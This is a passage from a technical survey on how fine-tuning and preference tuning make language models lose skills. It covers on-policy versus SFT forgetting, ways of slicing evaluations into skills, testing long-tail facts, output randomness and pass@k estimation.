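Chen and colleagues conclude that models forget less when they train on-policy, meaning on answers the current model has written itself. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when they wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Removing the KL penalty, another possible cause, made little difference except when Llama models trained on IFEval.

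*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. It proves, for a simplified setting, that on-policy training ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a prompt with correct answer A half the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 40%. On-policy training with a reward for correctness raises A and B in proportion, towards 83% and 17%. SFT on demonstrations that always give B pushes B towards 100%. At those limits the model always answers correctly in both cases, but its KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 after on-policy training and log(1/0.1) = 2.3 after SFT.

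Shenfeld and colleagues also found that this distance predicts forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence from the original model to the tuned one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In their language models it accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small experiment, so comparing two models' weights is a poor way to estimate the damage. When the researchers built SFT data with the smallest possible divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger divergence on a new task should disrupt old skills.

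Other work supports the general pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), on-policy training on programming problems preserved other abilities better than SFT on a teacher's successful answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that SFT on science questions disrupted more of the model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning did, but taught the new task faster.

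### Why the protection may not carry over to preference tuning

Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, as did Shenfeld and colleagues, but preference tuning rewards answers that people like. In the example with A and B, both correct answers survive because both earn the reward. If the reward model gives a high score only to A, on-policy training removes B. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows the role of style in a mathematical model of classification. In that model, SFT on correct examples causes forgetting because it also fits the examples' style. Reinforcement learning avoids this by treating all correct answers alike, but it would not do so with a reward model that scores style.

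*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can keep old behaviour when the target distribution explicitly includes it. The proof has a similar limit, because little of the old behaviour remains in the target if the reward model scores it badly.

On-policy training alone may not preserve a model's skills. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3's translation score fell further during RLHF than during SFT, even though RLHF trained on the model's own answers and included a KL penalty.

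DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, often from other models, so it may lack even the advantage of on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a related method that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. DPO might cause less because, unlike SimPO, it uses a reference model.

Luo and colleagues explain why a KL penalty can fail. Training computes it only on prompts from the current task, but preserving an old skill requires the model's behaviour to stay the same on prompts for that skill. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

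B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the mean KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At a D of 0.02 the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee at all. The mismatch could also explain why a hundredfold increase in the penalty did not undo the losses in Ouyang and colleagues' smallest model.

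In Luo and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning caused forgetting, but less than SFT did. Between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence, a four-billion-parameter model's score fell by an average of 10.9 points under GRPO and 22.5 points under SFT across the five tasks. Adding the usual KL penalty reduced the GRPO drop to 6.5 points at this size, but the researchers found no consistent improvement in final accuracy across three model sizes.

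The damage to the model's older abilities was uneven. After GRPO, its score on MathVista, a test of math with pictures, rose from 56.9% to 65.1%. Its score fell from 68.2% to 47.6% on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, and from 71.6% to 53.7% on descriptive questions about scientific charts. The last drop is surprising because the final training task was about financial charts, so evaluators should not assume that a skill is safe just because tuning included something similar.

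Fine-tuning can even cause losses on the task being trained. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool and saved 100 checkpoints during the run. The final model solved 2,808 of the test questions, but 4,553 questions were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Some of that gap is probably instability rather than forgetting. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question at each checkpoint, independently of the others, would solve it at three or more of 100 checkpoints 88% of the time.

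## Dividing an evaluation into skills

Each proposed cause of skill loss would damage different skills, such as translation, recalling obscure facts or answering in an unusual style. To check this, an evaluator has to decide which questions belong to which skill. These labels can come from the benchmark itself, from a list of abilities written by experts, or from a language model that reads the questions. Another option is to rate how much of each ability a question requires.

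### Subject labels

Many benchmarks come with questions already labeled by category. With MMLU, for example, an evaluator only has to group the results by subject and compare the scores before and after fine-tuning. The benchmark's creators chose the labels without seeing the results, so nobody can suspect the evaluator of choosing categories to suit a conclusion.

A subject label gives a question's topic but may not show which skills a model needs to answer it. One physics question may need a remembered fact, while another needs a formula and some long division. If fine-tuning weakened a model's arithmetic, its scores might fall slightly in physics, chemistry, economics and accounting, which would look like four small losses of knowledge. Subject labels also vary between benchmarks, which makes it hard to pool questions that test the same skill.

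### A taxonomy written by experts

Experts can instead start from a list of abilities, find or adapt tests for each one, and decide how to score them. CapTrack, the test suite by Thede and colleagues, is a detailed example that divides abilities into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted ideally, WILL covers what it does by default, and HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions. The table shows some abilities from each group.

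| Group | Ability | Tests | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | Using information in the prompt | HotpotQA, BoolQ | Correct answers, and whether the passage supports them |
| CAN | Keeping skills in other languages | MGSM, XTREME | Correct answers |
| WILL | Willingness to answer | GSM8K, HarmBench, RULER with the question cut off | How often the model complies or refuses |
| WILL | Style and level of detail | MT-Bench, OASST1 | Length, hedging and formatting |
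| HOW | Keeping to an output format | MMLU-Pro and GSM8K with answers in JSON, a structured data format | Whether a program can read the answer |
| HOW | Using tools | BFCL, MNMS | Choice of tool and of the inputs to it |

The full suite draws on 28 benchmarks and about 19,300 samples. (The sizes listed for the individual benchmarks add up to only 14,541. Rephrased and reformatted copies of some questions may account for the rest.)

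This scheme lets the same questions test several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, can show whether a model gets the right answer, still gets it when the problem is reworded, attempts the problem at all, and can put its answer in JSON. If only the JSON score falls, the model has probably kept its mathematical ability.

The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Thede and colleagues ran every model with the same settings, without tuning them to each one, so a lower CAN score could still come from a prompt that no longer suits the model. One of the WILL tests is also hard to interpret. The researchers cut the last 100 tokens, including the question, from long RULER prompts. They describe good behaviour as recognizing that something is missing, but the score measures how often a model attempts a response instead of refusing. A model that declined to answer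 because there was no question could therefore appear to have got worse.

Experts also disagree about which skill a test belongs under. CapTrack classes HellaSwag, usually described as a test of common sense, as a test of robustness to new domains. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) puts it under language. CapTrack puts TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, under CAN, but Harmon and colleagues say it measures default behaviour. A reader who sees that a "robustness" score fell therefore needs to know which tests went into that score.

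Writing a taxonomy takes expert time, and so does checking the scoring. In CapTrack, a language model judges 14 of the 52 measures. To leave less to its judgment, the researchers asked it narrow questions, such as whether a source supports one particular claim. When they tried other judges, the measured changes had a mean standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across judges. This variation is small compared with the largest losses they found, but it matters for changes of one or two percent. A taxonomy also covers only what its creators thought of. CapTrack doesn't measure writing in dialect separately, for example.

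### Relative change and severity bands

Thede and colleagues report every result relative to the score before tuning:

relative change = (score after − score before) / score before

A fall of less than 1% counts as "none", 1% to 5% as "minor", 5% to 10% as "moderate", 10% to 20% as "major", and more than 20% as "catastrophic".

Relative change puts accuracy, answer length and refusal rates on one scale. It also depends less on how strict the judge is. If a model's score falls from 80% to 72% under a lenient judge and from 40% to 36% under a strict one, the absolute loss is eight points under the first and four under the second, but the relative loss is 10% under both.

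The drawback is that the same absolute loss can fall into very different bands. A drop from 80% to 75% is "moderate", while a drop from 20% to 15% is "catastrophic". That may be fair, since the second model has lost a quarter of its correct answers. But low scores are based on few correct answers, so chance can easily change them by a large fraction. LiveMathBench has 100 problems. If a model solved 20 of them before tuning, each lost answer would lower its score by a relative 5%, and a net loss of five would count as catastrophic.

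Guessing can make a loss look smaller than it is. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. A fall from 30% to 28% is a relative loss of only 6.7%, but the margin above chance shrinks from five points to three, a loss of 40%.

The size of a relative change also depends on whether you count successes or failures. CapTrack reports faithfulness as one minus the rate of unsupported claims. If that rate doubled from 5% to 10%, faithfulness would fall from 95% to 90%, a relative loss of 5.3%. A doctor who relies on the model's summaries would probably care more about the doubling. Evaluators who use the bands should therefore also report the raw scores from before and after fine-tuning.

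### Skills named in a worked solution

Sometimes the skills a question needs only become clear when someone solves it. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used this idea to label questions automatically. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a step-by-step solution to each question and give the skill used in each step several names, from broad to narrow. For a question about sheet music, the names for one step might be "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". The question then belongs to three slices, one for each name.

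The researchers merged names with nearly the same meaning, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation". They found these names with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists. For each skill, they then pooled the questions from all the benchmarks. This helps with rare skills, because a skill with 20 questions in each of six benchmarks has 120 in total. Pooling increased the number of usable slices by 51%.

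The researchers labelled about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which combine images with text. GPT-4o produced 128,000 different skill names, but after these were merged, only 332 skills had at least 100 questions each. The researchers call that threshold arbitrary.

To check the labels, they gave three other models each question with a list of skills. Half were skills GPT-4o had listed for that question, and half were picked at random from other questions to catch a model that approved everything. The models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's skills relevant. In a smaller check of 640 skills, people judged 95.7% relevant. The models approved skills at about the same rate for questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which matters because a benchmark needs questions that some models get wrong.

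The random skills in these checks are easy to reject, since computing molar mass clearly has nothing to do with a question about sheet music. They don't show whether the checkers would reject a skill that only seems relevant. A skill can also be relevant without affecting the result. The sample solution shown to GPT-4o lists reading comprehension as the skill for reading the answer options, which would put nearly every multiple-choice question in that skill's slice. GPT-4o may also have left out some skills, which is harmless only if the omissions are random.

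Moayeri and colleagues used the slices to compare GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose overall accuracies were within 0.4% of each other. Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. All three models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they show how much models with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ on individual skills.

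The size of these gaps may be partly due to luck, as the largest gaps in a long list tend to be, and these are among the largest of several hundred. Gemini was also behind on several other legal skills, but those results are not independent confirmation, because each skill has several names and one legal question can appear in several legal slices.

The method is computationally expensive mainly because it generates a long solution for every question. Asking GPT-4o only to list the skills takes less computation, but in a test on 1,195 questions it gave 6.3 skills per question instead of 10.0, and more of them were too narrow to form a useful slice.

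### Skill trees

*EvalTree* (2025) arranges questions in a hierarchy, in four steps:

1. A language model describes the capability that each question tests.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar descriptions, then divides each group into smaller ones, down to single questions.
4. A language model names each group by summarizing the descriptions within it.

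The evaluator can then score a model on every group. Suppose a tree contains 600 mathematics questions, and tuning raises the total score from 70% to 71%. One level down, the score on the 200 geometry questions falls from 64% to 58%. Below that, correct answers rise from 80 to 82 on the 120 plane geometry questions but fall from 48 to 34 on the 80 solid geometry questions. The evaluator finds this loss without having to guess beforehand that solid geometry should be scored separately.

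This requires one short description per question and one summary per group, which probably takes less compute than writing full solutions. But each question has only one place in the tree. A problem that needs both algebra and geometry goes in the branch its description most resembles, so a loss of algebra could appear under geometry. The group names can be misleading, since a summary may fit most of a group's questions but not all. Searching hundreds of groups for the biggest fall also makes false alarms more likely, even though building the tree doesn't involve a model's answers.

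### Ratings of what a question demands

The methods so far mostly treat a skill as either present in a question or absent, even though multiplying two six-digit numbers takes much more arithmetic than adding 2 and 3. The ADeLe scales, from 2025, rate how much of each ability a question demands.

To use this approach, an evaluator first describes the levels of each ability, then has people or a model rate every question on every scale. Suppose a scale for logical reasoning runs from 1 (one obvious step) to 5 (a long chain of dependent steps), and that a model gets these results:

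| Reasoning demanded | Correct before tuning | Correct after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 4 | 55% | 40% |
| 5 | 30% | 18% |

The model has kept its simple reasoning but lost some of its ability to follow long arguments. If accuracy changes evenly between levels, the level at which it answers half the questions correctly has dropped from 4.2 to about 3.7. Each question is rated on every scale, so the ratings can also describe problems that need several abilities.

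The number of ratings grows quickly, since rating a thousand questions on ten scales takes 10,000 ratings. Difficult questions may also score highly on several scales, which makes it hard to tell which ability the model has lost. General scales are poorly suited to detecting the loss of specific knowledge, such as Swahili grammar or maritime law, unless someone adds a scale for it.

Ratings can also help shorten a test. Thede and colleagues used Scales++, a tool that rates questions on cognitive scales, to choose smaller samples from large benchmarks.

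### Testing whether the slices make sense

Whatever method produced the slices, two labellers working separately should mostly agree on them. Raw agreement can be misleading for rare skills. Suppose two people each mark 10% of the questions as needing spatial reasoning. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of the questions (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 92%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

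(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

This is much less impressive than 92%. Agreement also depends on the form of the question. Moayeri and colleagues found that models agreed more when they checked a given list of skills than when each wrote its own list.

A useful slice should also predict results on new questions that test the same skill. Moayeri and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on skills in MMLU-Pro, which has no images, with its accuracy on the same skills in the other benchmarks, and found correlations of at least 0.79. Some of this correlation could arise because certain skills are hard for every model. They found stronger evidence when they sent each question to whichever of the three models had done best on its skills elsewhere. This raised accuracy by about 3%, which would be unlikely if the differences between models were only noise. But they did not test whether choosing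 a model by subject, such as law or chemistry, would have worked equally well.

For fine-tuning, a slice has to predict changes in scores, not just the scores themselves. An evaluator can test this by randomly splitting each slice in half. Suppose the scores on three slices change by −10, 0 and +4 points in the first halves and by −7, +1 and +3 in the second. Predicting each second half from its own first half gives squared errors of 9, 1 and 1, a total of 11. Predicting all three from the first halves' mean change of −2 gives 25, 9 and 25, a total of 59, so the slices are clearly informative. If they predicted no better than the mean, the evaluator would have little reason to report them separately.

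When a question needs several skills, an evaluator can't tell from a lower score which skill has declined. Suppose a chemistry problem requires a remembered fact and a calculation, and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently. It then solves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of such problems. If fine-tuning lowers its success at calculation to 70%, its score falls to 63%, although it has forgotten no chemistry. To find the cause, the evaluator needs separate questions for recalling the fact and for doing the calculation.

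Moayeri and colleagues created such questions from the individual steps of GPT-4o's solutions. They asked each question in several ways and counted how often a model contradicted itself. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their slice scores were low, with a correlation of −0.675. Consistency is an imperfect measure because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

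The evaluator should divide the questions into slices before seeing the results. Someone who already knows which answers changed can nearly always find a label that fits the ones that went from right to wrong. A pattern noticed afterward, such as losses on questions about rivers, is worth testing on new questions about rivers, but the original answers cannot confirm it.

### Groups that depend on the results

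Harmon and colleagues tested models on 12 benchmarks with nearly 100 subdivisions and sorted these into nine groups, with names such as "Logic", "Culture" and "Liberal Arts". They describe the groups as coherent in meaning, but also say that they grouped tasks to show similar trends in forgetting and improvement.

Grouping tasks with similar trends makes each group's average more representative of its tasks, but it also makes the groups look more different than they are. As an extreme example, suppose tuning has no effect on 100 tasks and the measured changes vary randomly with a standard deviation of five points. If someone sorts the tasks by these changes and divides them into nine groups, the worst group will show an average fall of about 8.5 points. Harmon and colleagues did not sort by results alone, and it is unclear how much the trends influenced their choices. Still, the agreement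 within a group is not independent evidence that its tasks share a skill.

Some of the placements are also hard to justify by meaning. The "Knowledge" group includes questions about global facts, but also object counting and MCTest, a reading test. Formal logic is under "Math", while logical fallacies are under "Logic". Marketing and accounting are under "Science & Tech".

"Culture" is the most important case because it is one of the groups in which Harmon and colleagues report the most forgetting after instruction tuning. It consists of only two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. One is about sports and the other is about recommending films, so "Sports and film tasks" would be a better name. MMLU's questions on world religions are in "Liberal Arts". A fall in "Culture" is therefore evidence about those two tasks and doesn't show that a model has lost its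 knowledge of customs, religion or literature.

The groups could still be useful as a hypothesis. An evaluator could form them using one set of models and check whether scores on the same tasks rise and fall together in another set. Harmon and colleagues also promised to release the results for each question, which would let others regroup the tasks.

### Choosing how fine the slices should be

A loss in one skill can go unnoticed in a broad slice of the evaluation, but a narrow slice may have too few questions to detect it. The following procedure is one way to choose a breadth between the two.

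1. List the losses that would change a decision. A law firm with clients in Spain, for example, may have no use for separate scores in algebra and geometry. Add skills that the likely causes of damage put at risk, even if few users need them.

2. Write a one-sentence rule for each slice and have two people label the same sample of questions. If they often confuse two slices, rewrite the rules or merge the slices. Let a question carry several labels if it needs several skills.

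3. Decide how large a loss in each slice would matter, and check that there are enough questions to detect it (a later section explains how). If not, add questions before considering a merger. CapTrack, for example, uses 500 MGSM questions in ten languages. An even split would leave 50 per language, so a single answer would change a language's score by two points. The full benchmark has 2,750 questions, so an evaluator who needs a separate score for Swahili can get many more without writing any.

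4. Try the slices on an earlier pair of models that will not be part of the final comparison. If two parts of a slice change differently, and do so again on a second half of the questions, split it. If two slices always change together and would lead to the same decision, merge them. Keep a rare skill separate if its loss would matter, even when the pilot shows nothing unusual.

5. Save the labels, rules and any weights in a dated file, then test the models. Report the broad slices together with the narrow ones inside them, and mark any slice created afterwards as exploratory.

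## Testing rare skills and long-tail knowledge

Existing benchmarks often contain almost no questions on some of the skills an evaluator wants to test. For obscure facts, the evaluator can collect more questions. But the evaluator instead needs to sample many answers to the same question when a task has no single right answer, such as picking a number at random, or when a model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts.

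### Sorting facts by how often they appear

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often a fact appeared in a model's pretraining data by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They grouped trivia questions by this count, in bins of 1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on. The accuracy of the open model BLOOM-176B rose from 25% at about 10 documents to over 55% at about 10,000.

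Two checks count against the possibility that rare questions are simply harder. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for 100 questions from each bin. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves seem to matter.

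The counts are rough. Of 300 sampled documents that the researchers read, 33% contained the answer, another 27% had some relevant information, and the rest had none. The researchers also discarded questions with a count of zero as probable errors, which may have removed some of the rarest facts. A simpler count, of documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer, no longer predicted accuracy among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents.

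Few developers publish their pretraining data, but a public collection of text can often substitute for it. Across five such collections, Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts for the same questions. An even easier option is PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works, which evaluators usually sort by the number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Page views measure how often people look up a subject, which is not quite the same as how often web pages mention it.

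Newer models still do worse on obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested longer texts about entities of known popularity. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure ones.

### Comparing two models bin by bin

A random sample of questions would contain few from the rarest bins. If the rarest bin holds 3% of a collection, a sample of 2,000 includes only about 60 questions from it. Drawing the same number from each bin is better, and weighting the bins by their natural shares gives an overall score if one is needed. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity groups.

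Suppose an evaluator draws 500 questions per bin and gets these results:

| Relevant documents | Base model | Tuned model | Change in points | Share of base model's score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 16% | 12% | −4 | 25% |
| 10–100 | 28% | 23% | −5 | 18% |
| 100–1,000 | 45% | 41% | −4 | 9% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 60% | 57% | −3 | 5% |

Accuracy falls by about the same number of percentage points in every bin. As a share of what the base model got right, the loss is five times larger in the rarest bin than in the most common one. The share is usually the better measure here because fine-tuning can't remove facts the base model never learned.

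The bins should also contain similar kinds of questions. If the rarest bin is mostly about footballers' birthplaces and the most common one is mostly about capital cities, a difference between them could come from the type of fact rather than its rarity. Using birthplace questions in every bin avoids this.

Evaluators need to count wrong answers and refusals separately in each bin. *Beyond Questions* shows that precision (the share of a model's statements that are true) and recall (the share of the known facts that it states) can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 for the least popular entities to 0.47 for the most popular, while its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Similarly, a model that becomes more cautious after tuning could state fewer obscure facts but make fewer errors about them.

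### Does preference tuning harm rare facts more?

There is almost no direct evidence on this question. The survey by Badhe and colleagues asserts that RLHF imposes an alignment tax on long-tail knowledge, but none of the seven works it cites in that passage is a study of rare facts. They are:

- the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, whose tests covered reading, translation and common sense
- a review of open problems in RLHF by Casper and colleagues
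- a paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant
- a mathematical argument by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF can suppress minority preferences
- a study of output variety by Kirk and colleagues
- *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*
- *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, by Peng and colleagues

The survey also says that empirical studies show heavy instruction tuning can worsen calibration on long-tail facts, but it cites only the last two sources for this, and neither is about long-tail facts. The hypothesis is reasonable, since reward models are trained mostly on common topics, but these sources don't establish it.

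In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on numerical facts, such as the area of a lake. They sampled 8 to 12 answers to each of 100 questions and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. The base version of gemma-3-27b, an open model from Google, got 88% right, and the tuned version got 59%. The tuned version did no better (58%) when given the same unfinished sentences to complete as the base model.

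The gap was 35 points for gemma-3-12b but only 8 for gemma-2-27b and Mistral-Nemo, so it seems to depend on how a developer tunes the model. All these scores are probably a little high, because the researchers tried several wordings on the same 100 questions and reported the score for the best one.

Khalil and Mourad then ran a larger test with six kinds of fact, using gemma-3-27b. The base model scored higher on all six. Its lead was 20 points for areas and 16 for seating capacities, but only 1 for which countries share a border. Both models scored about 95% on borders, which left little room for a difference, and only areas and capacities had numerical answers. Either of these could explain the pattern, though it could also mean that tuning leaves common knowledge intact. The questions were not sorted by frequency. The test also compared finished instruction-tuned models, so the results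 cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of earlier stages.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether popularity predicted which facts a model lost during supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, with their identifiers. The model already knew 43 of the 800 pairs in their sample. It lost 24 of these during training, and popularity did not predict which. With only 43 facts, the study could easily have missed a real effect. They also counted a fact as lost if the model got it wrong at any point in 20 passes through the data, even if it later got it right again.

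*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) also compared models before and after training. It trained six models with rewards for factual accuracy and sorted PopQA into quarters by popularity. Mean accuracy rose by 12.3 points for the most popular quarter and 7.0 for the least popular. This was not preference tuning either, but it shows that post-training can improve accuracy more on popular facts without reducing it on obscure ones.

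Results from continued pretraining, which trains a model on more ordinary text, are suggestive but mixed. *AFCS* (2026) compared ways of turning Wikipedia articles into training text and found that the choice affected accuracy much more for obscure entities than for popular ones. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models briefly learned updated facts about common entities and then forgot them, but hardly learned any about rare entities. A count of forgotten facts would therefore have been higher for common entities.

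Many rare facts seem to be stored but hard to recall, which is one reason to take the hypothesis seriously. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of Wikipedia pages. For 10 of 13 models, the two groups differed much more in how often the model could recall a stored fact than in how often it had stored one. A small disturbance during tuning might make a hard-to-recall fact unreachable.

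Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a base model, its SFT version and its preference-tuned version the same questions, sorted by frequency. The Tulu 3 models would suit this test because their developers released a version after each training stage.

### Tasks whose right answer is a distribution

When a model is asked for a random number between 0 and 10, any whole number in that range is a valid answer, but the model has failed if it answers 7 nearly every time across 1,500 trials. Most benchmarks score one answer per question, so they cannot detect this kind of failure.

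*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from the Tulu 3 project: one trained with SFT, one with SFT and DPO, and the full version with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Llama-Instruct, Meta's tuned version, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (training on the best of several generated answers).

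They first collected 1,500 valid numbers from each model. To measure how uneven the results were, they used Pearson's χ², which adds up

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

over the eleven possible numbers. With 1,500 draws, the expected count for each number is about 136. The base models were not perfectly even, and 7 was their most common answer too. But the tuned models' χ² values were roughly ten times higher or more, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The larger models were less even than the smaller ones.

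West and Potts raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, for each tuned 8B model until its next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added variety consisted of invalid answers.

When the researchers asked for ten random numbers in a row, some tuned models did better than the base model. These are the χ² values for the combined sequences, where lower means more even:

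| Size | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu SFT | Tulu DPO | Tulu full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.9 | 115.1 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| 70B | 29.2 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

All three 70B Tulu models chose numbers more evenly than their base model, partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only 0.15% of such sequences contain none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none. A model that never repeats a number can use all the numbers equally often and still be easy to predict, since after nine numbers only two possibilities remain. Evaluators should therefore check the order of the numbers as well as how often each one appears.

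### Games that punish predictability

West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that could read the model's probability for each move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. Suppose a model plays rock with a probability of 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The program plays paper, so the model loses 50% of the time, ties 30% and wins 20%. Its net score, wins minus losses, is −30 points. A model that chose each move with equal probability would score 0 on average.

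In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. If the model chose each place equally often, its net score would be 71.4, which implies seven hiding places, since the model would win six times out of seven and lose once. The table shows the net scores for both games.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
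|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The base model did best in every column, though it was far from ideal play. The Tulu versions are successive stages of one training process, so comparing them shows when the losses arose. In hide-and-seek at 70B, the score fell by 45 points in SFT, another 36 in DPO and only 3 in the final reinforcement learning stage. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO reduced performance more than SFT did at both sizes. So preference tuning accounts for a large part of the loss but not all of it.

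The tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do. The base models did not show this pattern consistently.

The models also wrote four-line poems, and people compared the poems two at a time. Each of the four topics had five poems from the 70B base model, five from Llama-Instruct and five from the full Tulu model. The judges made separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

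A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics. If all 15 poems had been equally likely to win each time, the chance of this would have been about 1%. Poems from tuned models won for pleasantness on all four topics and for preference on three. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so tuning towards what people prefer might well favour pleasant poems over original ones. But four topics is a small sample, and comparing only the winners doesn't show how good a typical poem was.

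This work built on earlier evidence that RLHF reduces variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied two base models on summarizing and following instructions. RLHF models handled prompts unlike those in training better than SFT models did, but their answers were much less varied. Because the comparison was with SFT, it doesn't measure any variety lost in SFT itself. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives a more recent example of reduced variety, in which models failed to choose evenly among options.

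An evaluator can build similar tests from any task with a known distribution, such as simulating dice or drawing names in given proportions. If the deployed model can run code, it could call a random number generator, so failing to simulate dice may not matter, but a generator is less help when the task is to write ten different opening lines for a story.

### Solutions found only in many samples

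A model may be able to solve a problem but do so rarely. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A test that samples only one answer would nearly always record a failure.

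The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from samples. The standard method, from OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. For example, if 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Each set of five samples is a fair trial of five attempts, so averaging over all of them introduces no bias. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

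The choice of k in pass@k can reverse a comparison. Suppose a base model solves each of 60 problems on 40% of attempts and each of another 40 on 2%. After tuning, it solves those in the first group on 80% of attempts and those in the second on 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 24.8% to 48%, but pass@256 falls from 99.8% to 69%. The tuned model is more useful to someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can generate hundreds of solutions and check them automatically, as programmers sometimes do.

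### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, including mathematics and programming. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. The researchers concluded that this training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

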